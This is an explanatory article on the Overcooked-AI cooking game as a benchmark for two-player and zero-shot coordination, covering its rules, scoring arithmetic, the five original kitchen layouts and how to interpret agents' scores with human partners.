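# Overcooked-AI as a benchmark for two-player coordination

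## What Overcooked-AI is and what it was built to test

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to test whether an artificial agent can work with a partner it has never met. The kitchen is a grid with counters, one or more pots, dispensers for onions and dishes, and a place to serve finished food. Each player controls one cook. The players share one score and earn points only by delivering soup. In the original game, each player sees the whole kitchen at all times.

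Suppose the kitchen has a single pot, and the soup in it has just finished cooking. One cook should bring a dish, lift the soup out and serve it, while the other fetches onions for the next soup. It matters little which cook does which job. But if both fetch a dish, one dish is useless and the pot stands empty until somebody goes back for onions. If both fetch onions, the finished soup stays in the pot and they have nowhere to put the onions. The cooks can't talk, so each has to guess from the other's movements what they will do next, and a wrong guess wastes both cooks' time in a game of fixed length.

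### Where the game comes from

Overcooked-AI is based on *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game by the British company Ghost Town Games in which up to four people prepare dishes to order against the clock. Carroll, Shah and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Princeton reduced the game to onions, dishes and soups in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted a setting where coordination is hard but the learning algorithms of the time still worked, and they believed nobody had designed one. The code is public as a Python package, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*. The paper came with five kitchen maps, or layouts, which are still in use. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports its scores on the same five.

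The original version of Overcooked-AI is fully observable, though descriptions of it often get this wrong. At every timestep (one tick of the game, in which both cooks choose an action simultaneously), each player has access to the whole state, including where the partner stands, what the partner is carrying, and what is in each pot. Carroll and colleagues described the game as a multi-agent Markov decision process, which consists of states, agents, their actions, a rule for how the joint actions change the state, and a reward, with no private observations for each player.

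The confusion probably has two causes. Much of the theory of coordination uses a more general model, the Dec-POMDP, whose full name contains the words "partially observable". The model also covers fully observable games, in which every agent's observation is the state itself, so calling a game a Dec-POMDP doesn't mean that it hides anything from the players. Later versions of the game also do hide information, including the one that Gessler, Ellis and colleagues built in *OvercookedV2* (2025) and the "Overcooked-PO" of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). Some recent work, such as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), calls the original "Overcooked v1", which helps distinguish it from later versions. In every version, players can't see their partner's next move.

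The reward is sparse. The team gets 20 points for each soup it delivers and nothing for earlier steps, such as handling onions and dishes. Researchers usually add bonuses for those steps during training, but the bonuses don't count toward the game's score.

### Why a partner's mistake matters more than an opponent's

By 2019, self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or past versions of themselves, had produced programs that performed impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. This is surprising because such agents have never played against people, who play differently, so a human opponent puts them in situations they didn't encounter in training. Carroll and colleagues asked why this does so little harm, and proposed that the agents still do well because the games are competitive.

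Two small games illustrate the point. In each, the AI agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends with a score.

The competitive game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent tries to make the number high, and the human tries to keep it low. The agent plans for the worst case. If it goes right, a competent human will go left and limit the number to 3. The worst case on the other branch is lower, so the agent goes right, expecting 3. The human then goes right by mistake, and the agent gets 7.

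In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff (a common-payoff game). The highest payoff is 8, which they get if the agent goes left and the human then goes right. The agent assumes that a sensible partner will go right, so it goes left. The human also goes left, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

The blunder is the same kind of event in both games. The difference is in what the agent's expectation was worth. Write $u(a,b)$ for the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human plays $b$. In the competitive game the agent picks the $a^*$ that maximises $\min_b u(a,b)$, and by the definition of a minimum

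$$u(a^*,b)\;\ge\;\min_{b'}u(a^*,b')=3\quad\text{for every } b.$$

Three was a floor, and any departure from best play by the opponent could only leave the agent where it was or lift it. In the cooperative game the agent picks the $\hat a$ that maximises $\max_b u(a,b)$, and so

$$u(\hat a,b)\;\le\;\max_{b'}u(\hat a,b')=8\quad\text{for every } b.$$

Eight was the highest payoff the agent could get by going left. If its partner departs from the expected play, the agent's payoff stays the same or falls, and the agent's reasoning for going left doesn't establish how much it could fall.

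The cooperative agent lacks a correct expectation of what this particular partner will do. Making it plan for the worst too would do no harm in the small game, where no branch has a worse outcome than the 1 on the left, but it would work poorly in a kitchen. An agent that prepares for the least helpful partner imaginable will never rely on the partner for anything, so it has no reason to start a soup that neither cook can finish alone.

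The 2019 paper applies the argument to a kitchen with two pots. The human stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the agent faces the other pot, which still needs an onion. The counter layout makes it easier for the human to fill pots and for the agent to serve. The best joint plan is therefore for the human to turn round and add the onion while the agent fetches a dish and delivers the finished soup. But the human seems to be reaching for a plate. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser, so both will go after the same soup and neither will fill the second pot.

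There was also contrary evidence, since teams that mixed people with self-play-style agents had already performed well in the team games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues answered that the advantage there may have come mainly from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and it also applies to some degree to Overcooked-AI. In most of the original kitchens, one competent cook can deliver soups alone, so a team can score respectably even if one player contributes little. They found that agents trained from the start with a capable model of a human often never learned to play well and left the model to collect the reward alone.

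The two small games show only that a mistake *can* be ruinous when the score is shared. Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to measure how often real partners depart from the agent's expectations and how many soups the team loses as a result. They hypothesized that agents trained to play well with other AI agents would do much worse with people, and that using human data in training would improve performance significantly. Their experiments supported both hypotheses, though less strongly with real people than with a learned model of human play.

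### Policies, self-play and conventions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. In Overcooked research, it is usually a neural network that takes the state of the kitchen as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO improves the policy in small steps by removing the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its old value in one update.

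In self-play (SP), two policies are trained together and then tested together. The training aims to maximize $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, the average total reward when one cook follows $\pi_1$ and the other follows $\pi_2$. In cross-play (XP), the researcher runs the same training several times from different random starting points, pairs cooks from different runs, and records how well they score with a partner they have never played with. The SP-XP gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

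The gap would be zero if there were only one good way to play. Usually there are several, and a training run settles on one by chance. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid hitting each other. Two robots that train together may learn to both swerve right or both swerve left, and either works perfectly. Robots from separate runs will crash half the time. An arbitrary but workable arrangement like this is called a convention. In a kitchen with a central block of counters, one convention is for both players to walk clockwise.

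In a clash of conventions, unlike in the two small games, each robot plays flawlessly, but for a partner other than the one it has. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem either. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in such a game are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one a training run finds.

The effect can be large. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on one another's hints. Agents from one strong self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method, some of which used a slightly different network. Hanabi depends heavily on conventions about hints, so these scores can't be assumed to apply to Overcooked, where both cooks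 can see everything.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means working well with an independently trained partner from the first game. Hu and colleagues formalized this as the question of which learning algorithm several designers should agree on beforehand when each must build an agent. The designers may not agree on the strategies that the algorithm produces, and their agents meet only once, with policies already fixed.

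Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. When every lever is worth 1 point, strangers can only guess, and they average 0.1. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 instead. Two agents trained together by self-play will learn to pull one of the nine levers still worth 1, since that gives them the highest score. Agents from separately trained pairs will then match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, and two strangers who both notice this will score 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds this lever by randomly shuffling the interchangeable options during training, so that no agent can rely on its partner's arbitrary choice.

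Treutlein and colleagues later showed that this definition does not quite capture the intended problem. Other-play can have several optimal solutions that are incompatible with each other, and fixing this requires a tie-breaking rule, which is another arbitrary agreement made in advance. They proposed that designers be allowed to share high-level ideas about the algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds. By that standard, cross-play between runs that differ only in their random seed is a lenient test.

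Hu and colleagues report a similar result. The self-play agent they tested with people had scored 20.99 in Hanabi with partners that differed from it only by seed. With 20 members of a board-game club, it averaged 9.15, while the other-play agent averaged 15.75. The sample is small and they call the result preliminary, but it supports their description of cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy. A method that fails cross-play is unlikely to work with people, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will.

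Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenge the field to build a single agent that can join teammates it does not know on a task to which all of them can contribute. They compare this to a pick-up football game among strangers. To compare two candidate agents, they propose taking a team known to be competent, replacing one random member with each candidate in turn, and recording the scores over many teams and tasks. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list three assumptions behind the problem: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they behave or learn, and everyone shares a common goal, though some may also have goals of their own.

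Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives exactly the same reward. Hu and colleagues see the two problems as closely related, with two differences. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent can usually learn about its teammates during play. It must also cope with any teammates it meets, whereas a zero-shot agent may assume that its partner is also built to play with strangers.

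The second difference changes which lever is best to pull. If the available teammates all come from self-play, they will be spread over the nine levers that pay 1. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent that has learned to suit them will also pull one of those nine. The zero-shot answer, the 0.9 lever, would earn nothing with these teammates. The best possible teammate for one population can therefore be useless in another, so a score with "unseen partners" is hard to interpret without knowing who the partners were.

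Overcooked papers use "zero-shot" loosely. Carroll and colleagues' agents had to play with people, who follow no agreed learning algorithm, so their task is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to the problem Hu and colleagues defined. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* nevertheless uses "zero-shot" for tests with real people and with models trained on human play. In this looser sense, the term means only that the two players have not practiced together.

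## The rules: actions, cooking steps and timing

At each timestep in Overcooked-AI, each cook chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay or interact. In the original game, the cooks start every episode in fixed cells, facing up, and their actions have deterministic effects.

### Moving and interacting

A move action also turns the cook. "Left" makes the cook face left and, if the next cell on that side is free floor, moves them one cell. If a counter, pot or dispenser is in the way, the cook only turns. The tutorial *Overcooked* adds that turning takes no extra action when the way is clear, so a cook facing left can move up in a single action. Its writer found no official document of the rules and tested them by hand on the December 2023 version of the code.

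The "interact" action works only on the tile the cook is facing. Its effect depends on that tile and on what the cook is holding.

| Tile the cook faces | In the cook's hands | Result of "interact" |
|---|---|---|
| Onion or dish dispenser | nothing | takes an onion or a dish |
| Counter with an item on it | nothing | picks up the item |
| Empty counter | onion, dish or soup | puts the item down |
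| Pot with fewer than three onions | onion | adds the onion |
| Pot with finished soup | empty dish | scoops the soup into the dish |
| Serving hatch | soup in a dish | delivers the soup for 20 points |

An interact action that the rules don't allow does nothing and wastes the timestep. The dispensers never run out. A cook holds one item at a time, so a soup of three onions always takes three trips to the pot. The cooks can't pass items directly to each other. One has to put the item on a counter for the other to pick up, which is quickest where a counter stands between them.

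The numbers that code uses for actions differ between implementations. In the tutorial's key map for the official package, 0 is up, 1 down, 2 right, 3 left, 4 stay and 5 interact. DI-engine's *Overcooked*, a page in the manual of a reinforcement-learning library, labels 2 "East (Left)" and 3 "West (Right)", which looks like a mistake. CoGrid's *Overcooked*, which documents a re-implementation of the game, uses 2 for left, 3 for right and 4 for picking up and dropping. It also has a seventh action, which operates a button in one variant. If an agent trained on the official package were moved to CoGrid without translating the numbers, it would walk left when it should walk right, and try to pick up or drop things when it should stand still.

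### When the cooks get in each other's way

Both cooks act at once, so their moves can conflict. Gessler and colleagues describe how conflicts are resolved in their version, which can reproduce the original game's dynamics. The program first computes where each cook would end up if the other weren't there. If both would end up in the same cell, either because both head for it or because one walks into a partner who is standing still, both stay where they were. Two neighbours who try to swap places also stay put. Otherwise, a cook can step into a cell that the partner is leaving in the same timestep.

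After the moves, the program carries out the interactions one at a time, starting with the first cook, and then updates the pots. The order rarely matters, but if both cooks reach for the same dish on a counter, the first cook gets it.

Neither cook has right of way, so two cooks who keep trying to enter the same cell can block each other until the episode ends. The models that Carroll and colleagues trained to copy human play sometimes got stuck this way, so they made a model take a random action once it had been in the same position for three timesteps.

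### From onions to a served soup

A soup in the original game takes five steps:

1. The cooks put three onions in a pot, one at a time.
2. The soup cooks for 20 timesteps.
3. A cook takes a dish from the dish dispenser.
4. That cook scoops the finished soup into the dish.
5. A cook carries the soup to the serving hatch and delivers it.

A cook can fetch the dish at any time before scooping the soup, even before the first onion goes in. The other steps have a fixed order because cooking requires three onions, scooping requires a finished soup, and delivery requires a filled dish.

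Two cooks still have plenty to do at once. They can share the onion trips, or one can fetch onions while the other gets the dish. During the 20 timesteps of cooking, they can pick up an onion for the next soup or leave some on the counters. They can't add those onions to the pot until somebody has emptied it, but in a kitchen with two pots they can fill the other one.

### One soup in Cramped Room, step by step

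Cramped Room is the smallest of the five original kitchens, with one pot and six floor cells. The grid below follows the one in CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts*. X is a counter, P the pot, O an onion dispenser, D the dish dispenser and S the serving hatch. *a* to *f* mark the floor cells.

```
X X P X X
O a b c O
X d e f X
X D X S X
```

Only cell *b* touches the pot, so every onion has to go in from there and every soup has to come out there.

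Suppose one cook works alone, starting in *b* and facing the pot. To add an onion, the cook goes left to *a*, which leaves them facing the dispenser, and interacts to take one. They then go right to *b*, press up to face the pot, and interact again to put the onion in. Each onion takes five timesteps, so the third goes in at timestep 15.

If the third onion goes in at timestep 15, the soup is ready to scoop 20 timesteps later, at timestep 35. Meanwhile, the cook moves left to *a* and down to *d*, interacts to pick up a dish, then moves right to *e* and up to *b*. This takes five timesteps, so the cook is facing the pot at timestep 20 and has nothing to do for the next 14. The cook scoops the soup at timestep 35, moves right to *c* and down to *f*, and interacts to deliver it at timestep 38.

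Carroll and colleagues saw their self-play agents use the same three actions for the delivery: right, down, interact. The agents kept trying to take this route when a human blocked it by standing in the top right corner, even though going round through *e* takes only one more timestep.

Each later soup takes the lone cook 39 timesteps, with 16 for the three onions, 20 for cooking and 3 for delivery. The first onion trip now takes six timesteps instead of five because it starts from *f*.

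A second cook can shorten the time between scooping one soup and adding the third onion for the next, though not the cooking time itself. The lone cook needs 19 timesteps for this, and the table shows one way for a pair to do it in 10. At the start, cook 1 has just scooped a soup in cell *b*, and cook 2 is waiting in *e* with an onion.

| Timesteps after the scoop | Cook 1 | Cook 2 |
|---|---|---|
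| 1 | right to *c* | up to *b* |
| 2 | down to *f* | adds the first onion |
| 3 | delivers the soup | left to *a* |
| 4 | up to *c* | takes an onion |
| 5 | turns to the onion dispenser | right to *b* |
| 6 | takes an onion | turns to the pot |
| 7 | stays | adds the second onion |
| 8 | left to *b* | left to *a* |
| 9 | turns to the pot | takes an onion |
| 10 | adds the third onion | down to *d* |

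The new soup then cooks for 20 timesteps. In that time, cook 1 fetches a dish and returns to *b*, and cook 2 takes the next onion to *e*, so they are back where they started with a soup ready to scoop. They deliver one soup every 30 timesteps.

This routine depends on timing, because at timesteps 1 and 8 one cook steps into *b* just as the other steps out. If the cook in *b* stays a timestep longer, the other walks into them and loses a timestep too. At timestep 7, cook 1 has to wait with an onion in hand because cook 2 is still using the only cell next to the pot.

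### What 260 points means

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play on Cramped Room, using the original rules and a full view of the kitchen. With their training partners, the agents averaged 259 points per episode, or nearly 13 soups at 20 points each. An episode lasts 400 timesteps, so they delivered a soup about every 31 timesteps. Cooking takes 20 of those, which leaves about 11 for everything else.

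The actual spacing has to be slightly tighter, because the first soup starts with an empty pot and no onions in hand. If the first delivery comes at timestep $t_1$ and later ones follow every $k$ timesteps, the number of soups in an episode is

$$n = 1+\left\lfloor\frac{400-t_1}{k}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the lone cook, $t_1=38$ and $k=39$, which gives 10 soups. Two cooks can deliver their first soup by timestep 36 from any starting cells, and with $k=30$ they reach 13. The trained agents therefore score about as much as a pair following the routine in the table, whatever routine they actually use.

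A pair can do better by using the cooking time to leave one onion on the counter below *e* and another on the counter to the right of *f*. After the next scoop, cook 2 adds the onion they are holding, steps down to *e* to pick up the one on the counter, and adds it at timestep 6. Cook 1 delivers the soup, picks up the onion beside *f*, and adds it at timestep 8. This saves two timesteps per soup, just enough for a fourteenth soup.

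No pair can make sixteen soups in an episode. Between one soup and the next, the cooks have to use the pot four times from the same cell, once to scoop and three times to add an onion. After each use, the next cook needs at least one timestep to step in and another to interact, so the third onion goes in at least 6 timesteps after the scoop. Cooking takes another 20, so scoops are at least 26 timesteps apart. Sixteen soups would need at least 390 timesteps between the first scoop and the last, which leaves too little time to cook the first soup.

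| Who is cooking in Cramped Room | Timesteps per soup | Soups in 400 timesteps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cook, no wasted moves | 39 | 10 | 200 |
| One cook who also leaves onions on counters | 37 | 10 | 200 |
| Two cooks, as in the table above | 30 | 13 | 260 |
| Two cooks who also leave onions on counters | 28 | 14 | 280 |
| Upper limit for any pair | 26 | 15 | 300 |

So a second cook adds three or four soups to the ten that one very efficient cook can make. The team can reach 200 points without the second cook's help. If the second cook stands in *e* for the whole episode, the first can fetch the dish by way of *a* and still deliver a soup every 39 timesteps. Most of the evidence of coordination in this kitchen therefore comes from the soups beyond those ten.

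People are much slower. When Carroll and colleagues collected games between pairs of humans, they threw out those that scored roughly below what one person could achieve alone, which they put at 220 points for Cramped Room. Those games lasted about 1,200 timesteps, so 220 points works out at about one soup every 109 timesteps. The lone cook scored 200 in a game of the usual length, a third as long.

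### Rule differences that change the score

All these counts assume that the soup starts cooking by itself once three onions are in the pot, as HumanCompatibleAI's *Instructions*, the lab's guide for human players, describes. According to the *Overcooked* tutorial, in the December 2023 version of the official code a cook has to interact with the full pot to start the cooking. Gessler and colleagues' version can be set either way.

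Having to start the pot manually adds one action per soup, which is enough to lower the score here. If the cook who adds the third onion immediately interacts again, the pair's routine takes 31 timesteps per soup instead of 30. With otherwise identical play, the pair delivers 12 soups in 400 timesteps instead of 13 and scores 240 instead of 260. An agent trained under the automatic rule may do far worse, because it has never needed to interact with a full pot that isn't cooking.

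The version of the code matters when comparing a new result with an old one. The 2019 experiments used HumanCompatibleAI's *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning* code, which needs a specific older version of the game and, according to its documentation, shouldn't be expected to work with the current one. The lab now keeps that code only for reproducing the 2019 results.

The newer package also adds tomatoes to the onions and allows soups with one, two or three ingredients, which makes nine possible soups. The manual start is useful here because a pot with two onions might be complete or might need a third.

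A layout file can set which soups count, how much they are worth and how long they cook. The tutorial's example, for a kitchen called "you_shall_not_pass", leaves the standard three-onion soup off its list of orders. Each onion is worth 21 points and adds 15 timesteps of cooking, while each tomato is worth 13 points and adds 7 timesteps. A soup of two onions and a tomato is therefore worth 55 points and cooks for 37 timesteps. It is also one of the kitchen's bonus orders, which are usually worth double, so delivering it can earn 110 points.

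The lowest possible score in the original game is zero, but some versions take points away. Gessler and colleagues' version has an optional 20-point penalty for delivering the wrong soup, so a team can finish below zero. CoGrid has a kitchen where orders appear at random and expire after 300 timesteps. The team loses 20 points for each expired order and 20 for each soup that nobody ordered.

Cooking times and episode lengths also vary. In CoGrid's standard Cramped Room, soup cooks for 30 timesteps and episodes last up to 1,000. A pair using the routine above would deliver 24 soups there and score 480 points, though they would serve soup more slowly than in the original. VS-Bench, a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses episodes of 50 timesteps and a cooking time of 5.

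Converting a score to points per timestep doesn't make episodes of different lengths fully comparable, because every episode starts with an empty pot. Carroll and colleagues tested planning agents, which search ahead for a good sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. To save computation, they ran these agents for only 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four. The pair in the table would deliver three soups in 100 timesteps, which scales to 240 points, but it scores 260 in a full episode.

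Some research games called "Overcooked" are different games from Overcooked-AI. In the commercial original, the cooks have to chop ingredients. The Overcooked Wiki's *1-1 (Overcooked!)* lists the first level's onion soup as three onions, chopped and cooked. Overcooked-AI left out the chopping, but other research versions kept it.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use one of these, in which cooks chop lettuce, onions and tomatoes with knives, put them on plates and deliver the dish. Players choose high-level actions such as "get tomato", "chop" and "deliver", and a path-finding program works out the cell-by-cell moves. This removes most of the difficulty of two cooks getting around each other, leaving the players to work out who should do what.

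The scoring also uses a different scale. A team earns 1 point for delivering the right dish and 0.5 points for each correct chop, and loses 0.1 points at every step. A pair that chops one vegetable and delivers the right dish after 20 steps scores −0.5.

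## Choosing a kitchen: what each layout asks of the pair

The layout determines which mistakes a pair can make. Cooks separated by a wall of counters can't bump into each other, and when only one cook can reach the onions, neither can score alone. Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five layouts to be difficult either because the cooks get in each other's way or because they have to find a good division of work.

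| Layout | Name in the 2019 code | Floor cells | Pots | Can one cook deliver soup alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | simple | 6 | 1 | yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | unident_s | 14 | 2 | yes, from either side |
| Coordination Ring | random1 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| Forced Coordination | random0 | 6 | 2 | no |
| Counter Circuit | random3 | 14 | 2 | yes |

Current code uses the ordinary names in lower case, such as "cramped_room", as the MOSAIC platform's page *Overcooked* shows. The 2019 names still cause confusion. HumanCompatibleAI's instructions for the old code include a command that loads an agent called "simple_bc_test_seed4", where "simple" means Cramped Room, not an easy setting. The three "random" layouts are the same in every episode. Names with a suffix refer to different maps, so "random0_medium" is not a medium-difficulty version of Forced Coordination, and scores on the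 two aren't comparable. Printing the grid is the safest way to check which map a name refers to.

In the grids below, X is a counter, P is a pot, O is an onion dispenser, D is a dish dispenser, S is a serving hatch, and a dot is a floor cell. The timestep counts assume the original rules and cooks who waste no moves.

### Cramped Room

The worked example in the previous section uses this kitchen. When the soup is ready, the cook with the dish has to stand in the one cell that touches the pot, and the partner, who is probably carrying the next onion, has to wait nearby. Each side of the room has an onion dispenser, so a workable convention is that each cook fetches onions from their own side and one of them does all the serving.

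The typical failure is a blocked path. For example, self-play agents didn't go round a human in the top right corner. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned this during the game and kept out of the corner. The team then scores better only because the human has adapted. A test of whether the *agent* can give way therefore needs some partners who don't learn, or a record of who stepped aside.

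It also helps to know what the agent can do alone. CoGrid's *Overcooked* lists a one-player version of Cramped Room, which could provide that baseline.

### Asymmetric Advantages

```
X X X X X X X X X
O . X S X O X . S
X . . . P . . . X
X . . . P . . . X
X X X D X D X X X
```

The cooks have separate rooms, each with onions, dishes and a hatch, and share the two pots in the wall between them. They can't collide, and each can make soup without the other. But the left cook is close to the hatch and far from the onions, while the opposite is true for the right cook.

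| Task | Left cook | Right cook |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch one onion and add it to the top pot, starting at that pot | 9 timesteps | 4 timesteps |
| Deliver a soup after scooping it from the top pot | 2 timesteps | 5 timesteps |

The right cook doesn't have to walk, because the onions and the top pot are next to the same cell. The best convention is for the right cook to fill the pots and the left cook to serve. Each cook can also run their own pot, which works but wastes both advantages.

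The timing problem is deciding which pot to attend to next. If the right cook fills only the top pot, that cook spends much of the game waiting for soup to cook, and the pair can deliver 13 soups in 400 timesteps. Alternating between the pots raises this to 24.

In the 2019 experiments, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the human to serve the soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one. Using both pots was the better plan, but the agent couldn't join in because it had learned to use only one.

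A self-play score is therefore a poor upper bound for this kitchen. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent paired with a model of a human outscored two self-play agents when it started in one of the two positions. When it started in the other, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to the human model. Results from this kitchen need a separate score for each starting position, or at least an equal number of games from each. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes an evaluation that swaps the starting positions every other episode.

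### Coordination Ring

```
X X X P X
X . . . P
D . X . X
O . . . X
X O S X X
```

The eight floor cells form a ring around a single counter. The cooks pick up onions in the bottom left corner and add them to the pots in the top right. One cook can do everything, but two have to agree on which way to walk. The ring is one cell wide and cooks can't swap places, so if they meet head on, one has to turn back.

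For a cook carrying an onion, both routes take four steps. But the trip from the dish dispenser to the pots takes three steps clockwise and five counterclockwise, as does the trip from the pots to the hatch, so a natural convention is for both cooks to walk clockwise. Another is to pass items over the middle counter, with one cook staying near the onions and the other near the pots.

The timing problem arises because the cooks can reach the pots only from the top right corner cell. A cook who waits there with a dish until one soup is ready also stops the partner from adding onions to the other pot.

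Carroll and colleagues describe their self-play agents as "very headstrong" in this kitchen. For any given part of the task, an agent usually played as if everybody would walk in one particular direction. People had no such preference, so the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way. An agent trained with a model of human play was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to the pot, but with onions it tended to follow the human's choice of route. That fits the distances, because changing direction adds two steps with a dish but none with an onion.

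These failures come from watching games. Carroll and colleagues didn't count how often they happened, and they call their reading of them speculation.

Coordination Ring is useful for testing whether an agent can follow its partner's direction of travel, but the pair has little else to coordinate. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) criticises the layout for this, noting that a few simple choices, such as going left or right, control most of the interaction. An agent that happens to prefer the same direction as its partner can score well even if it ignores what the partner does.

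### Forced Coordination

```
X X X P X
O . X . P
O . X . X
D . X . X
X X X S X
```

In Forced Coordination, the left cook has the onions and dishes, and the right cook has the pots and the serving hatch, so neither can deliver a soup alone. Every soup takes four handovers across the counters between them, three for the onions and one for the dish. The counters also keep the cooks from colliding, and each cook can do only the jobs on their own side.

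The pair still has to coordinate timing. The left cook can put an onion on the top middle counter every four timesteps, and the right cook can move one from there to a pot at the same rate. At some point the left cook has to stop sending onions and send a dish. If all three middle counters hold onions when a soup is ready, a dish can't cross until somebody clears a space. A simple convention is to use the top counter for onions and keep the bottom one for dishes.

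The kitchen is also hard to learn in. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* explains that the left agent earns a reward only if the right agent has already learned what to do with the items it receives. The right agent can't learn this until the left agent passes it some items, which rarely happens when both act at random.

In this layout, agents can't leave a human model to earn all the reward, as they often did in others, because the pair can't score unless both players work.

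In Forced Coordination, a low score may be the partner's fault, since even a perfect agent scores zero with a partner who never sends a dish. Carroll and colleagues' models of human play scored much lower than people did in this kitchen and in Counter Circuit, though most of them matched an average person in the other three. An agent's score with one of these models in Forced Coordination therefore partly reflects how badly the model plays.

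In their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues used a one-person score as a cutoff for human games. They give that score as 160 points for Forced Coordination, but one person actually scores zero in that layout.

### Counter Circuit

```
X X X P P X X X
X . . . . . . X
D . X X X X . S
X . . . . . . X
X X X O O X X X
```

Counter Circuit is a larger ring than Coordination Ring, with 14 floor cells around a long counter. The pots are at the top, the onions at the bottom, the dishes on the left and the serving hatch on the right. One cook can do the whole job by walking around the ring, and two can do it by walking in the same direction. As in Coordination Ring, the path is one cell wide, so cooks can block each other.

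The better but less obvious strategy is for the lower cook to stay by the onions and pass them over the central counter to the upper cook, who stays by the pots. The lower cook can place an onion on the counter every four timesteps, and the upper cook can move one into the pot just as fast. If both cooks instead carry onions all the way to the pot, the shortest round trip takes 16 timesteps, so together they add an onion every eight timesteps on average. Passing the onions doubles the supply and keeps the cooks from meeting.

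The upper cook must also stop in time to fetch a dish from three steps away and then carry the soup four steps to the hatch. Meanwhile, the lower cook can fill the counter with onions for the next soup.

Passing only works if both cooks understand it. An agent that waits by the pots for onions is useless to a partner who is carrying them round, and onions left on the counter are wasted if nobody picks them up. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured how often agents and people passed onions successfully in this kitchen. Their agent, which had trained with partners of varied preferences, did so more than the agents they compared it with, and it scored significantly higher with people. Successful passes are better evidence of coordination than the number of onions placed on the counter, because a lone cook can also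 save time by leaving two onions there and walking round with a third.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) call Counter Circuit the most challenging of the seven layouts they used in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

### Matching the layout to the question

A researcher can usually answer a specific question about an agent using one or two of these kitchens. The scores in each kitchen have at least one other possible explanation, which the experiment should rule out.

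| Can the agent... | Layout | What else could explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| give way in a tight space? | Cramped Room | The partner did all the giving way, or one cook made most of the soup. |
| take the job that its position favours? | Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook worked alone. |
| follow a partner's direction? | Coordination Ring | Both happened to prefer the same direction. |
| supply a partner, or use what a partner supplies? | Forced Coordination | The partner was unusually good or bad. |
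| join a strategy that only works if both use it? | Counter Circuit | Both cooks carried their own onions. |

An average score over all five kitchens doesn't separate these abilities. When Carroll and colleagues tested agents with real people, the agent trained with a human model beat the self-play-style agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. They suspect that the exceptions depend on how well training worked and how good the human model was in each kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the model was poor, so the agent still had the wrong expectations about people. An average would suggest a moderate advantage everywhere and hide the more useful finding that the method helps where the human model is good.

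Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When paired with people, all of their agents scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and differed clearly only in Counter Circuit. Including the two easier kitchens in an average makes that difference look smaller.

Raw averages also give more weight to kitchens where soup is quick to make. Yu and colleagues' agent, paired with models of human play, scored about 300 from one side of Asymmetric Advantages, 160 in Coordination Ring and 107 in Counter Circuit. If a new version scored 10% higher in Asymmetric Advantages and 25% lower in Counter Circuit, its average would still rise slightly. Dividing each score by the best known score for that kitchen corrects the weighting, but a gain in one kitchen can still hide a failure in another.

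In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) tested their method in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring because the human models for those three layouts had matched average players. That is a sensible reason, since the method relies on an accurate human model, but it leaves out the two kitchens where passing items matters most, so we can learn little about passing from their results.

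### Later layouts

The original five kitchens have only one soup to make, so the cooks can disagree only about how to make it. Yu and colleagues added two layouts with tomatoes so that the cooks could also disagree about which soup to make.

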